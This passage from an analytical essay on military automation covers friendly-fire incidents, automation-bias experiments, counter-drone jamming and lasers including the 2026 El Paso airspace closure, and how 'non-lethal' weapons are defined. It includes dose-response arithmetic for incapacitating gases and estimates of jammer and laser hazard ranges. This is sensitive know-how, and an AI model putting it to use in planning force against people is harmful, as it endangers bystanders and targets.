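Human crews sometimes make these mistakes too, which strengthens the case for automatic defence. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement.

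*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses both Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns as evidence that flaws in software development and procurement contribute to military accidents. This is compatible with crew error, because a system can hold the right information and still present it in a way that a frightened crew misreads. Vincennes therefore doesn't show that a machine acting alone would have been safer.

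The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake on the night of 21 December 2024, during attacks on American ships by Yemen's Houthi movement. They identified two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman as anti-ship cruise missiles and fired two missiles at them. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile hit and were rescued. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

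The Navy's investigation blamed the captain's decision to shoot, but also found failures that made the mistake easier to make. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in Link 16, the network that shares the positions of friendly forces, and in the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft. The crew on duty didn't know that this equipment had failed. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group.

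Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone warned over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer on watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have made much difference. The engagement was at longer range than a Phalanx would fight, but it shows that requiring a human decision doesn't help much when the human has bad information.

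The war with Iran that began in February 2026 has produced several more cases, though none so far clearly involves an automatic defence. On 2 March three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. In its statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM, the American command in the region, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* relays reports, based on preliminary findings, that a single Kuwaiti fighter shot down all three. If so, a pilot made the mistake, not the crew of a ground battery.

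An American F-16 also crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports the military's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had targeted it. The pilot ejected and survived. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, writes that the Pentagon has since replaced the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting".

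### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias is excessive reliance on automated advice, and algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both in a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

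Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft in partly obscured images, with either seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

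The main results come from the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the answer without help.

| Measure | Young members of the public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a predicted share of rounds in which the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

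The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. They also responded more to evidence of reliability, changing their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the source was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. The public's rates were almost the same in both cases. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

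One alternative explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested adviser, even one that is sometimes wrong. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, but the cadets had also volunteered for a small amount of course credit and took the test three years after the public did.

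The true rate at which participants rejected correct advice is probably much lower than the 45 per cent in the third row of the table. Kahn and colleagues treat these cases as rejection of correct advice and conclude that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias. But the 1,592 rounds they counted for the public are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45 per cent seems to include participants whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch.

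The experiment also differs from point defence because participants had to change an answer to follow the machine, whereas someone supervising an automatic weapon follows it by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. A supervisor might then find it easier to let a doubtful engagement continue than to stop it and risk being the person who let a missile through. The study could not test this kind of failure.

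Its advice was also wrong about half the time, whereas an air-defence system has to be right much more often to be useful. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of automation bias when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Supervisors may therefore be less likely to notice an error by a weapon with a better record.

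### When a veto helps

Even an alert supervisor can do harm by stopping an engagement that should have gone ahead. The earlier test for consulting an operator also works for a veto, if r is the share of wrong engagements that the supervisor stops and d the share of correct ones stopped by mistake. With p still the probability that the target is hostile, a veto prevents more harm than it causes when

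r / d > (p × harm prevented) / ((1 − p) × harm of a wrong engagement)

With the numbers used earlier for the gun over open sea, the right-hand side is 19 divided by 0.005, or 3,800. The supervisor would have to be 3,800 times as likely to stop a wrong engagement as a correct one, which no human could manage. A supervisor who vetoes individual shots there is more likely to endanger the ship than to protect anyone.

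Patriot's record in 2003 gives a much lower figure. Two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, so if the other nine targets were real missiles, p was about 0.82. If each missile would have killed five people and each wrong engagement killed two, the supervisor would need to be only about 11 times as likely to stop a wrong engagement as a correct one, which a well-informed person could plausibly do.

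The ratio depends heavily on what the supervisor can see. If the only evidence is the weapon's own display, a false track may look exactly like a real one, and a veto would stop right and wrong engagements about equally often. To do better, the supervisor needs a separate source, such as a camera, a flight schedule, a second radar or a pilot's voice on the radio, and enough time to use it. In the fastest cases in the timing table, no supervisor has enough time.

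For those cases, the useful human decisions come earlier. Officers can decide when to turn on automatic mode, which directions the gun may cover and whether friendly aircraft should keep away. They can turn it off when the identification equipment fails, if somebody tells them. The American exemption requires an operator who can intervene, but it doesn't require the operator to have independent information or a minimum time to act.

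### The missing number of engagements

Calculating an error rate from these accidents requires the total number of engagements, which militaries rarely publish. Hawley's figure for Patriot, two mistakes in 11 engagements, is an exception, but 11 is too few for a precise estimate. If every engagement had the same independent chance of being wrong, this figure would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent.

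The rate also depends on the choice of total. Suppose that friendly aircraft passed within range of a Patriot battery 20,000 times during the campaign. The system would then have shot down one aircraft in every 10,000 passes, which sounds much safer than two in 11. The first figure is useful to a pilot judging the danger of flying past, and the second to a commander deciding how far to trust the system when it identifies a missile.

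The share of wrong shots is also hard to estimate in the Gettysburg case. The Navy's investigation counted more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack its forces since October 2023. If American ships had fired once at each, the cruiser's two wrong shots would have been about 1 per cent of the total. But some attacks may have needed no response and others several missiles, so the real share could be considerably higher or lower. The figures of 1 per cent and two in 11 also do not show that human decisions are safer than automatic ones, because the ships and the Patriot batteries faced different threats and different amounts of friendly traffic.

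Counting accidents has the same flaw. The Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, which reviews friendly fire with depleted-uranium ammunition in the 1991 war, lists one incident involving a Phalanx. In a single night battle, American tank crews hit nine of their own side's vehicles. The tanks fired many more rounds at many more targets, in darkness and confusion, so these counts are weak evidence of whether people or machines identify targets better.

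Some mistakes go unrecorded. If a gun fires at a flock of birds over an empty sea, nobody is hurt and there is probably no public inquiry. The close calls that Patriot crews described in 1991 remained anecdotes. Attacks that get through are easier to count, but investigators still have to work out whether a faster or more automatic response would have stopped them.

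## Counter-drone systems and the harm they can cause

A counter-drone crew can learn much less from an object's speed and heading than a point-defence crew at sea can, because small drones travel about as fast as birds or cars and mostly belong to people who mean no harm. The Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) gives an official estimate of more than 1.7 million registered drones in the United States. In the last six months of 2024, officials detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the country's southern border.

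The harm from jamming a drone depends on how often the system picks the wrong object and on who else is within range of the signal. Jamming looks like the mildest force a machine could use, and the US directive on autonomous weapons allows a jammer to operate without human supervision.

### From detection to defeat

A counter-drone system first detects an object with radar, radio receivers, cameras or microphones. Software joins successive readings into a track, which records where the object has been and how fast it is moving. Small drones reflect little radar energy and fly low, where buildings and trees hide them or send back false echoes. A drone following a stored route may transmit no radio signal. *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, quotes a BAE Systems sales brochure that describes these problems, along with birds and bad weather. BAE sells counter-drone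 weapons, so it gains from stressing the difficulty, but engineers are unlikely to dispute the physics.

The system must then classify the object. Better sensors help it tell a drone from a bird or a balloon, but it must also work out who controls a drone and why. A camera may show a box under the drone, but not whether the box holds medicine, drugs or explosives.

Next, an operator or the software decides what to do. A drone flying at 15 metres a second takes 67 seconds to cover a kilometre, which is often enough time to zoom in with a camera or call the nearest airfield. An attack drone flying at 50 metres a second covers the same distance in only 20 seconds.

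The last step, which the industry calls defeat, is anything that stops the drone from doing what its pilot intended. The main methods fall into different categories under the American directive. Its fourth exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, without specifying technologies.

| Method | How it stops a drone | Kind of force | May it run unsupervised without senior review? |
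|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns out the control or navigation signal | Non-kinetic | Yes |
| Taking over the link | Sends commands that the drone accepts as its pilot's | Non-kinetic | Yes, unless it counts as a cyber capability, which the directive does not cover at all |
| Microwave weapon | Overloads the drone's electronics with a burst of radio energy | Non-kinetic | Probably |
| Laser | Heats the drone until a part fails | Non-kinetic | Unclear, because a weapon that burns a drone out of the sky may not count as non-lethal |
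| Gun | Hits it with bullets or fragments | Kinetic | No |
| Interceptor drone | Rams it or catches it in a net | Kinetic | No |

A gun or interceptor drone can be exempt from senior review if an operator supervises it and it is defending a base, ship or vehicle. A jammer can be exempt without meeting either condition, so senior officials may not check its risks to people and things that are not targets, even though its signal can affect other receivers in range.

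### Why most alarms can be false

The earlier example of a drone over a city assumed a mediocre detector that flagged 5 per cent of harmless drones. Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms if hostile drones are rare enough.

Suppose a system tracks 10,000 objects, of which 10 are hostile. It flags 99 per cent of the hostile objects and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore raises about 10 true alarms and about 100 false ones. Roughly nine in ten alarms are wrong, although the system classifies 99 per cent of all objects correctly.

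In general, if b is the share of tracks that are hostile, D the share of hostile tracks that the system flags and F the share of harmless tracks that it flags, then

share of alarms that are right = (D × b) / (D × b + F × (1 − b))

When b is small, the share of alarms that are right depends mostly on F. For half of them to be right, F has to be about as small as b, which in this example means one false alarm per 1,000 harmless tracks instead of one per 100. Raising D from 99 to 100 per cent would barely change the share.

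A second sensor helps if it makes different mistakes from the first.

| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9.9 | 99.9 | 91% |
| A second sensor, equally good and fully independent, must agree | 9.8 | 1.0 | 9% |
| The second sensor also repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms | 9.8 | 30 | 75% |
| One sensor, then a person who clears 90% of false alarms and 5% of true ones | 9.4 | 10 | About half |

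Sensors used to check each other can't realistically be fully independent. A metallised balloon reflects radar well and drifts slowly, and at night a thermal camera may show only a small blob where the radar detected something. A radio receiver is a better check on radar, because balloons and birds don't transmit, but it misses drones that fly without a radio link.

The person in the last row has a manageable job, since the software has reduced 10,000 tracks to 110, which take under four hours to check at two minutes each. But a person who sees only the machine's label and not the camera picture adds little, because supervisors readily accept automated advice. The check also fails in a swarm, when there isn't time to spend two minutes on each track.

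The same system's alarms are much more reliable in war. If 5,000 of the 10,000 tracks are hostile, it raises 4,950 true alarms and 50 false ones, so only 1 per cent of its alarms are wrong. A good record on a front line is therefore poor evidence that a system can run unsupervised over an American city, even if the equipment is the same.

### How force against a drone reaches people

When a drone loses its control signal, it usually follows a fallback programmed by its maker, such as hovering, landing or flying home. Flying home generally depends on satellite navigation. According to sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026), the British regulator has warned that interference can disable the return-home function and the digital fences that keep drones out of restricted areas. A jammer that blocks both control and navigation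 may therefore leave the drone adrift. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) describes the danger of a disoriented drone flying into another aircraft or crashing unpredictably. A one-kilogram drone hitting the ground at 20 metres a second carries about as much energy as a two-kilogram brick dropped from 10 metres, not counting any explosives on board.

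Jamming also affects devices other than the target. In clear air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a jammer's reach grows with the square root of its power. An operator who wants to be certain of stopping a drone 2 kilometres away might use 25 times the minimum power, which would overwhelm similar receivers up to 10 kilometres away. Hills and buildings shield receivers on the ground, but usually nothing shields an aircraft. A directional antenna narrows the affected area but does not protect anything flying behind the drone.

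Large British military trials have disrupted GPS receivers up to 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) away and at altitudes of up to 40,000 feet, sUAS News reports. The jammers that police use at public events are much weaker, but they often use the same frequencies as Wi-Fi, drone video feeds and the devices that small aircraft use to avoid each other. A jammer guarding a concert could therefore disable an ambulance service's drone as easily as an intruder's.

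Jamming by the US military may have contributed to four deaths in an air ambulance crash in New Mexico. Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, the plane hit a ridge in the Capitan Mountains while trying to land at Ruidoso, killing everyone aboard. The military was jamming GPS from the White Sands Missile Range, about 65 kilometres away. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, writes that federal investigators blamed the jamming for the plane's GPS failure, and that pilots had been warned to expect it.

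The investigators have not determined why the plane crashed. Newswav's *GPS went dark before deadly crash sparks new questions* (2026) reports that three other aircraft had GPS trouble at around the same time. Controllers gave the crew headings towards an instrument landing, which doesn't need GPS, and the military paused its jamming after controllers called. Shortly before the crash, the pilots said they could see the airport and would land visually. Darkness and terrain may therefore have mattered more than the jamming. Interagency Aviation Accident Prevention Bulletin's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says only that the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation.

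The jamming was partly a safety measure. *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), from the University of Texas Radionavigation Lab, explains that some tests in the area involve spoofing, which means broadcasting false GPS signals. To stop these signals from misleading civilian pilots, the Army put powerful jammers around the edge of the range, since a pilot with no GPS position at least knows that something is wrong.

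The White Sands test used much stronger transmitters than most counter-drone jammers, so it is weak evidence of how often such systems hurt anyone. But an unexpected drone leaves no time for the warnings that can precede a test, and even tests sometimes go ahead without them. *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Lisa Dyer, who runs the industry group, told a conference that a federal safety database contains cases in which no notice went out and pilots were caught off guard.

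Lasers affect a narrower area but reach a long way. Suppose a 20-kilowatt laser, the power The Cipher Brief gives for the one fired near El Paso, uses a mirror 20 centimetres wide to focus its beam on a drone 2 kilometres away. If the beam misses, it widens by about 10 centimetres for every kilometre past the drone. After 18 kilometres it is 1.8 metres wide and, ignoring losses in the air, still about eight times as intense as full sunlight. Such lasers are usually infrared, so a pilot wouldn't see the light or blink while the eye focused it onto the retina. A crew can prevent this by firing only when the drone is in front of a hillside or sky that the crew knows is empty.

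Bullets that miss a drone can cause harm where they land, as in the earlier example of a gun on a ministry roof. The Associated Press notes that systems that fire bullets are more common on battlefields than inside the United States.

The earlier comparison of expected harms needs another term to cover jammers. Jamming disrupts other receivers whether or not the drone is hostile. If S is the average harm to everyone else each time the system acts, a defender should engage when

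p × (harm prevented) > (1 − p) × (harm of a wrong engagement) + S

With the earlier figures for a jammer over a city, the left side was 0.04 deaths and the first term on the right was 0.0049. Jamming is therefore worthwhile only if S is below about 0.035 deaths per use. A weak directional jammer would easily meet that limit. A jammer near an airport would exceed it if one in every 4,300 uses crashed an airliner carrying 150 people. An operator watching the drone would not notice this kind of harm either, unless someone at air traffic control could call them.

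### El Paso, February 2026

The best-known American counter-drone accident involved a laser, and its main victims were travellers and hospital patients. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the civilian agency that polices the border, to use a military laser at Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso, Texas. On or around 9 February, CBP fired it at an object its staff took for a Mexican cartel's drone.

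Accounts differ on what, if anything, the U.S. military's anti-drone laser hit in the incident that closed El Paso's airspace, and most rely on unnamed officials. NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) reported that the object appeared to be a mylar party balloon. One of two sources who spoke to ABC News also called it a balloon, while the Associated Press reported that the laser hit no target. An administration official told reporters that cartel drones had entered American airspace and that the military had disabled them, but offered no evidence.

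CBP had not told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civilian flying, that it would fire the laser. The FAA was already concerned about what the laser could do to civilian aircraft and was due to discuss this with Pentagon officials later that month. Late on 10 February, the FAA closed the airspace within 10 miles of El Paso for ten days, citing only "special security reasons". Its own staff in the city did not know why. NOTUS's *‘Mass Confusion’* describes text messages in which a local air traffic manager told an operations manager at the airport about the closure and, when asked the reason, could say only "security".

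The White House intervened, and the FAA lifted the order after about eight hours (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico*). Fourteen flights had been cancelled by then (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026, *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace*). Mayor Renard Johnson said medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a cartel drone for the closure, but Representative Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso, said that was not what Congress had been told. Duffy later said closing the airspace had not been a mistake.

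Nobody has reported that the laser chose its own target. People decided to fire, and although they had time to look, they apparently mistook a balloon for a drone. As the base-rate example shows, such mistakes are to be expected when the sky holds many harmless objects. The directive on autonomous weapons would not have applied to CBP even if the laser had chosen the target. If the military let the same laser pick targets, the need for senior review could depend on whether the laser counts as non-lethal.

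About two weeks later the military used a laser near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles southeast of El Paso, against a drone that officials called "seemingly threatening". The drone belonged to CBP. The FAA closed more airspace, this time without affecting commercial flights. A shared flight schedule or a phone call could have prevented the mistake, because the military did not know who owned the drone, but CBP did. Smugglers do fly drones on that border every day, but both firings that became public that month went wrong, though two are too few to estimate an error rate.

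### The agreements that followed

Ding (2026) reports in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* that the Pentagon and the FAA tested the laser at White Sands on the weekend of 7 March to address the FAA's safety concerns. On 10 April they announced a safety agreement. The FAA (2026) said the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft with proper controls in place. Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026) explains that the agreement allows pre-approved use under defined conditions, which reduces the need for emergency closures. The agreement deals with how the El Paso closure happened, but not with the balloon incident, because a laser that is safe for airliners can still hit the wrong object.

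In June, Representative Gabe Vasquez of New Mexico introduced amendments that would require the Pentagon to report on how it coordinates with other agencies (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*). By then the laser already faced fewer legal obstacles. On the night of 25 August the military used one to bring down three drones in the Rio Grande Valley, and officials did not at first say whether the drones were over the United States or Mexico (Corpi, 2026, *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*). CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026) reports, using figures from the military, that the laser brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks and that the number of drones probing the border fell by three-quarters. Smugglers may have stopped flying because of the laser, or moved to another stretch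 of the border.

On 9 November the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced a broader memorandum of understanding on testing and using counter-drone equipment inside the country. Under the memorandum, the FAA will assess the safety of proposed systems and give the other agencies any technical data that show a danger, with recommendations for reducing it. If the FAA is still not satisfied, it can take its own protective measures, including restricting airspace. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the agencies did not publish the text and that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to add to the press release.

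The memorandum gives the FAA a say earlier than in February, when it learned of the laser's use only afterwards. The agency's strongest remedy is still to close airspace, which sent medical flights to Las Cruces that month. The press release describes reviews of whole systems, but most of the harm in this section depends on where and when a crew fires. A review could set conditions on firing, such as a maximum power near airports, but outsiders cannot tell whether it must. Hegseth said in the same announcement that the southern border had proved high-energy lasers could operate "rapidly and safely alongside civilian aviation", a generous description given the El Paso closure earlier that year.

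US Northern Command's next Falcon Peak exercise, which tests counter-drone equipment, will be the first in the series held in an urban area. Brigadier General Jason Rueschhoff, the command's director of operations, said that the main concern would be collateral damage, according to Vincent (2026) in *Northcom’s next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*. He contrasted a city with the Arizona desert, where there are few buildings or radars to interfere with. He gave no date or location for the exercise.

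A separate programme will put lasers and microwave weapons on five bases, including Fort Bliss, for a year, with ordinary service members operating them. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. military to host directed energy ‘shoot-off’ amid governmentwide counter-drone push* that Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said the science works but the military still has to learn to use the weapons on a working base. Meanwhile the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, has been widening commanders' authority to use such weapons.

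### Interceptors sold as fully autonomous

Interceptor drones avoid some of these problems. They don't disturb other receivers unless they carry a jammer, and they cost far less than missiles. The Congressional Budget Office found that the war with Iran had used up about two-thirds of the American stock of certain missile-defence interceptors by 1 August 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors*).

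Powerus, a startup in South Carolina, presented its Guardian 3 in October. Brett Velicovich, its president, described three generations of the product. A pilot flies Guardian 1 by hand. Guardian 2 launches towards a drone that a radar has detected, but a pilot must steer the final attack. Velicovich said Guardian 3 launches when the radar cues it, then finds and strikes the target using AI. These claims come from a company trying to sell the product, and even if Guardian 3 can find and hit a drone, the radar may have cued the wrong one.

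Guardian 3 is a good test of the American categories because it stops drones by colliding with them, while a jammer uses radio. The collision rules out the exemption for non-kinetic force, but Guardian 3 may qualify for the point-defence exemption if an operator can call it off. The operator would often have more time to do so than the crew of a Phalanx. An interceptor flying at 80 metres a second towards an attack drone approaching at 50 metres a second takes about 23 seconds to close a gap of 3 kilometres. In peacetime, that is long enough for the operator to notice an ambulance service's markings on a drone, if the interceptor sends back a camera feed.

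Ukraine has more experience with interceptor drones than almost any other country, but that experience supports full autonomy less than the marketing might suggest. Velicovich said that most Ukrainian interceptors are manually controlled by highly skilled pilots. He added that when the US government sent Ukrainian interceptors to the Middle East early in the Iran war, it found that other countries lacked such pilots. Velicovich has an obvious interest in this explanation, but his point about Ukraine is a concession, since it means that people can do the job by hand.

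On this evidence, the case for a fully autonomous interceptor depends more on a shortage of trained pilots than on speed. That shortage may be reason enough for a base under attack by a hundred drones. It is a weaker reason for a base in Texas that sees a few unknown drones a week, because one trained crew could look at each of them.

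## How "non-lethal" is defined and what the injury record shows

Unlike counter-drone weapons, which mostly hurt people by accident, rubber bullets, tear gas and electric stun weapons are meant to hurt people, though only briefly. A rule that reserved only lethal decisions for humans would let machines use these weapons if officials classed them as non-lethal. Officials can classify a weapon by what its designers intended or by how often it causes serious injury, and the same weapon can be non-lethal by one test but not the other.

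### What the designers intended

The Pentagon's main policy on non-lethal weapons is Directive 3000.03E, *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013). It defines them as weapons "explicitly designed and primarily employed to incapacitate" people or materiel immediately, while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. Their effects should be reversible, so that the target can function as it did before. The policy sets no maximum for deaths or injuries and acknowledges that some risk will remain.

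Under this definition, a rubber bullet is still a non-lethal weapon if it kills someone, and a rifle isn't one even if a soldier uses it only to shoot out tyres. Weapons are easy to classify by intent before anyone fires them, but the classification doesn't tell a commander how many people they will injure. The policy also lets forces combine non-lethal weapons with lethal ones to make both more effective, so the label doesn't mean the target will survive the encounter.

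The policy does not apply to jamming, several other kinds of electronic warfare, or cyber operations. This makes it unclear how the American rules on autonomy treat jammers, because the rules exempt unsupervised non-lethal, non-kinetic force from senior review only if it complies with the policy. Jammers may therefore not qualify, in which case they would need a supervising operator and a defensive role to avoid review. More likely, they do qualify, since the 2012 version of the autonomy directive gave some forms of electronic attack as an example of exempt force. They would then be exempt without having to meet the policy's requirement to study effects on people.

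### What the Pentagon measures

Department of Defense Instruction 3200.19, *Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW) Human Effects Characterization* (2012), adds a measured quantity, the risk of significant injury. Its glossary defines this as a weapon's potential to directly cause death, permanent injury, or an injury that needs medical care at index 1 or higher. Index 0 is first aid that the injured person or a comrade can give. Index 1 is emergency care from a first responder, including resuscitation, and index 2 is surgery or other advanced treatment. A broken leg therefore counts as a significant injury even if it heals completely, while a bruise does not.

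*Risk of Significant Injury Parameters for Non-Lethal Weapons Solutions*, from the Pentagon information centre DSIAC, describes the risk of significant injury as fundamentally a measure of how likely a weapon is to cause irreversible injury. The instruction's glossary also counts serious injuries that heal. Another passage in the instruction describes the figure given to commanders as the likelihood of injuries needing care at index 1 or 2, without mentioning permanent injury. The difference could matter for a damaged retina, which may need little emergency treatment but leave someone blind in one eye.

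Programme managers and specialists first identify what they don't know about a weapon's effects on people. They must assess the risks before engineering development begins, or as soon as practicable if the programme starts later. The specialists then grade how much is known about these effects from 1 to 9. Grade 1 means theory on paper, grade 4 means studies in small animals, grade 6 means tests in large animals or primates, and grade 9 means data from live firing and field use. A board of medical and safety officers reviews the evidence before each major decision to buy the weapon and writes a memorandum with recommendations.

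The board only advises, and the instruction sets neither a required grade nor a maximum risk. The offices that write a weapon's requirements decide what risk is acceptable, in consultation with its intended users. This flexibility is reasonable, because a device for stopping a truck bomb can justify more risk than one for clearing a gate. But if the label "non-lethal" determined whether a machine could act without human approval, the people who wanted the weapon would also set its harm threshold.

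The instruction also covers weapons aimed at objects, whose effects "must remain non-lethal to personnel". If a microwave device cut the engine of a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, its developers would have to consider the effect on the driver as well as on the electronics.

### The gap between disabling and injuring

A non-lethal weapon must deliver enough energy or chemical to work, yet cause permanent damage in very few people. The National Academies' *Discussion of Health Effects of Non-Lethal Weapons* presents this as the central dilemma for designers. Two curves describe it, one giving the share of people disabled at each dose and the other the share seriously injured. The dose can be the energy of a projectile, the amount of gas someone breathes or the length of an electric shock. The safety margin is the median injuring dose divided by the median disabling dose.

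A common assumption is that people's tolerances follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. If m is the median dose for an effect and s is the spread between people in natural-log units, then

share affected at dose D = Φ(ln(D / m) / s)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value.

Suppose the median disabling dose is 1, the median injuring dose is 5 and the spread is 0.5 for both. A dose of 1 disables only half the people. A dose of about 2.28 disables 95 per cent but also seriously injures about 6 per cent. The curves overlap even though the median injuring dose is five times the median disabling dose.

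This assumes that everyone receives the intended dose. In practice, wind thins a gas and a projectile loses speed with distance. If the delivered dose varies around its median with a spread of t, the combined spread is √(s² + t²). With t at 0.4, a median dose of 2.28 disables about 90 per cent of people and injures about 11 per cent, so the weapon is both less effective and more harmful. Raising the dose to disable 95 per cent again would injure about 19 per cent.

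A machine could help by delivering the dose more precisely or by adjusting it for each person. In the table, adjustment is assumed to halve the spread between people.

| Arrangement | Median dose needed to disable 95% | Seriously injured |
|---|---|---|
| Same dose for everyone, exact delivery | 2.28 | 6% |
| Same dose for everyone, uneven delivery | 2.87 | 19% |
| Dose adjusted to each person, uneven delivery | 2.17 | 4% |
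| Dose adjusted to each person, exact delivery | 1.51 | Almost none |

The last row is the least reliable because it depends on the extreme end of an assumed curve. Real curves may also be lopsided. Wang, Burgei and Zhou (2018), in *Dose-Injury Relation as a Model for Uncertainty Propagation*, propose a model that allows for this and for differences between the people in a test and the people a weapon will be used on.

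### Anaesthetic gas in a Moscow theatre

Russian forces used a gas to end the Moscow theatre siege of 2002. It was reportedly a derivative of the painkiller fentanyl, meant to make everyone inside unconscious. It killed 127 of about 750 hostages, or 17 per cent. Security forces then killed the unconscious captors, so the gas also made deliberate killing easier.

Klotz, Furmanski and Wheelis (2003), in *Beware the Siren's Song*, argue that such a toll was to be expected. They assume that a drug disables people by binding to one type of receptor in the body and kills them by binding to another, and that the share of people affected equals the share of receptors bound. Then

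share affected = 1 / (1 + median dose / dose)

If a drug has a safety margin of 1,000, disabling 99 per cent of people requires 99 times the median disabling dose, which kills 1 / (1 + 1,000/99), or about 9 per cent. Under a criterion attributed to the Pentagon's non-lethal weapons directorate, a non-lethal chemical should disable 98 per cent of its targets and kill fewer than 0.5 per cent. By the same calculation, that requires a margin of almost 10,000. Known sedatives and anaesthetics usually have margins of 5 to 10, and rarely above 20.

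The model's weak point is its unjustified assumption that if a drug binds half of one person's receptors, half of a crowd will be unconscious. This produces very flat curves, so the two effects overlap even when their medians are far apart. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the curves would be steeper if a drug had no effect until it had bound most of the receptors, though they expect differences between people to flatten the curves again. The log-normal model gives very different results.

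| Assumed curves | Margin needed to disable 98% and kill 0.5% | Deaths when 98% are disabled, if the margin is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Klotz and colleagues | About 9,750 | 83% |
| Log-normal, spread 0.5, exact delivery | About 10 | 0.5% |
| Log-normal, spread 0.5, uneven delivery | About 19 | 6% |

The Moscow toll was far below 83 per cent and fits better with the last row, since the same calculation with a margin of 5 gives about 32 per cent. One event can't establish which curve is right, especially as nobody has published the dose. Klotz and colleagues say that their model doesn't suit drugs that disable and kill through the same receptor, which may include fentanyl.

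Their broader conclusion is better supported than their figure of 10,000. People in a closed room keep inhaling the gas after they lose consciousness, and the researchers think the dose could easily reach ten times the planned level. Even with a safety margin of 20 and a steep dose-response curve, that would kill about three-quarters of those exposed. Forces also have a reason to use too much gas, because a captor who stays awake may shoot. The captors are likely to be young and fit, while the hostages may include children and people with weak lungs.

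A weapon that looks safe in animal tests at the middle grades of the Pentagon's scale could still kill people. In rats, the lethal dose of the drug sufentanil is 25,000 times the dose that relieves pain. In humans, full anaesthesia requires a blood concentration about 12 times the level at which breathing may already be at risk.

The death toll in Moscow depended on more than the dose. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted Russia's decision to use the gas but faulted the planning of the evacuation and medical care. A machine could release such a gas correctly and still kill many people if no ambulances were waiting.

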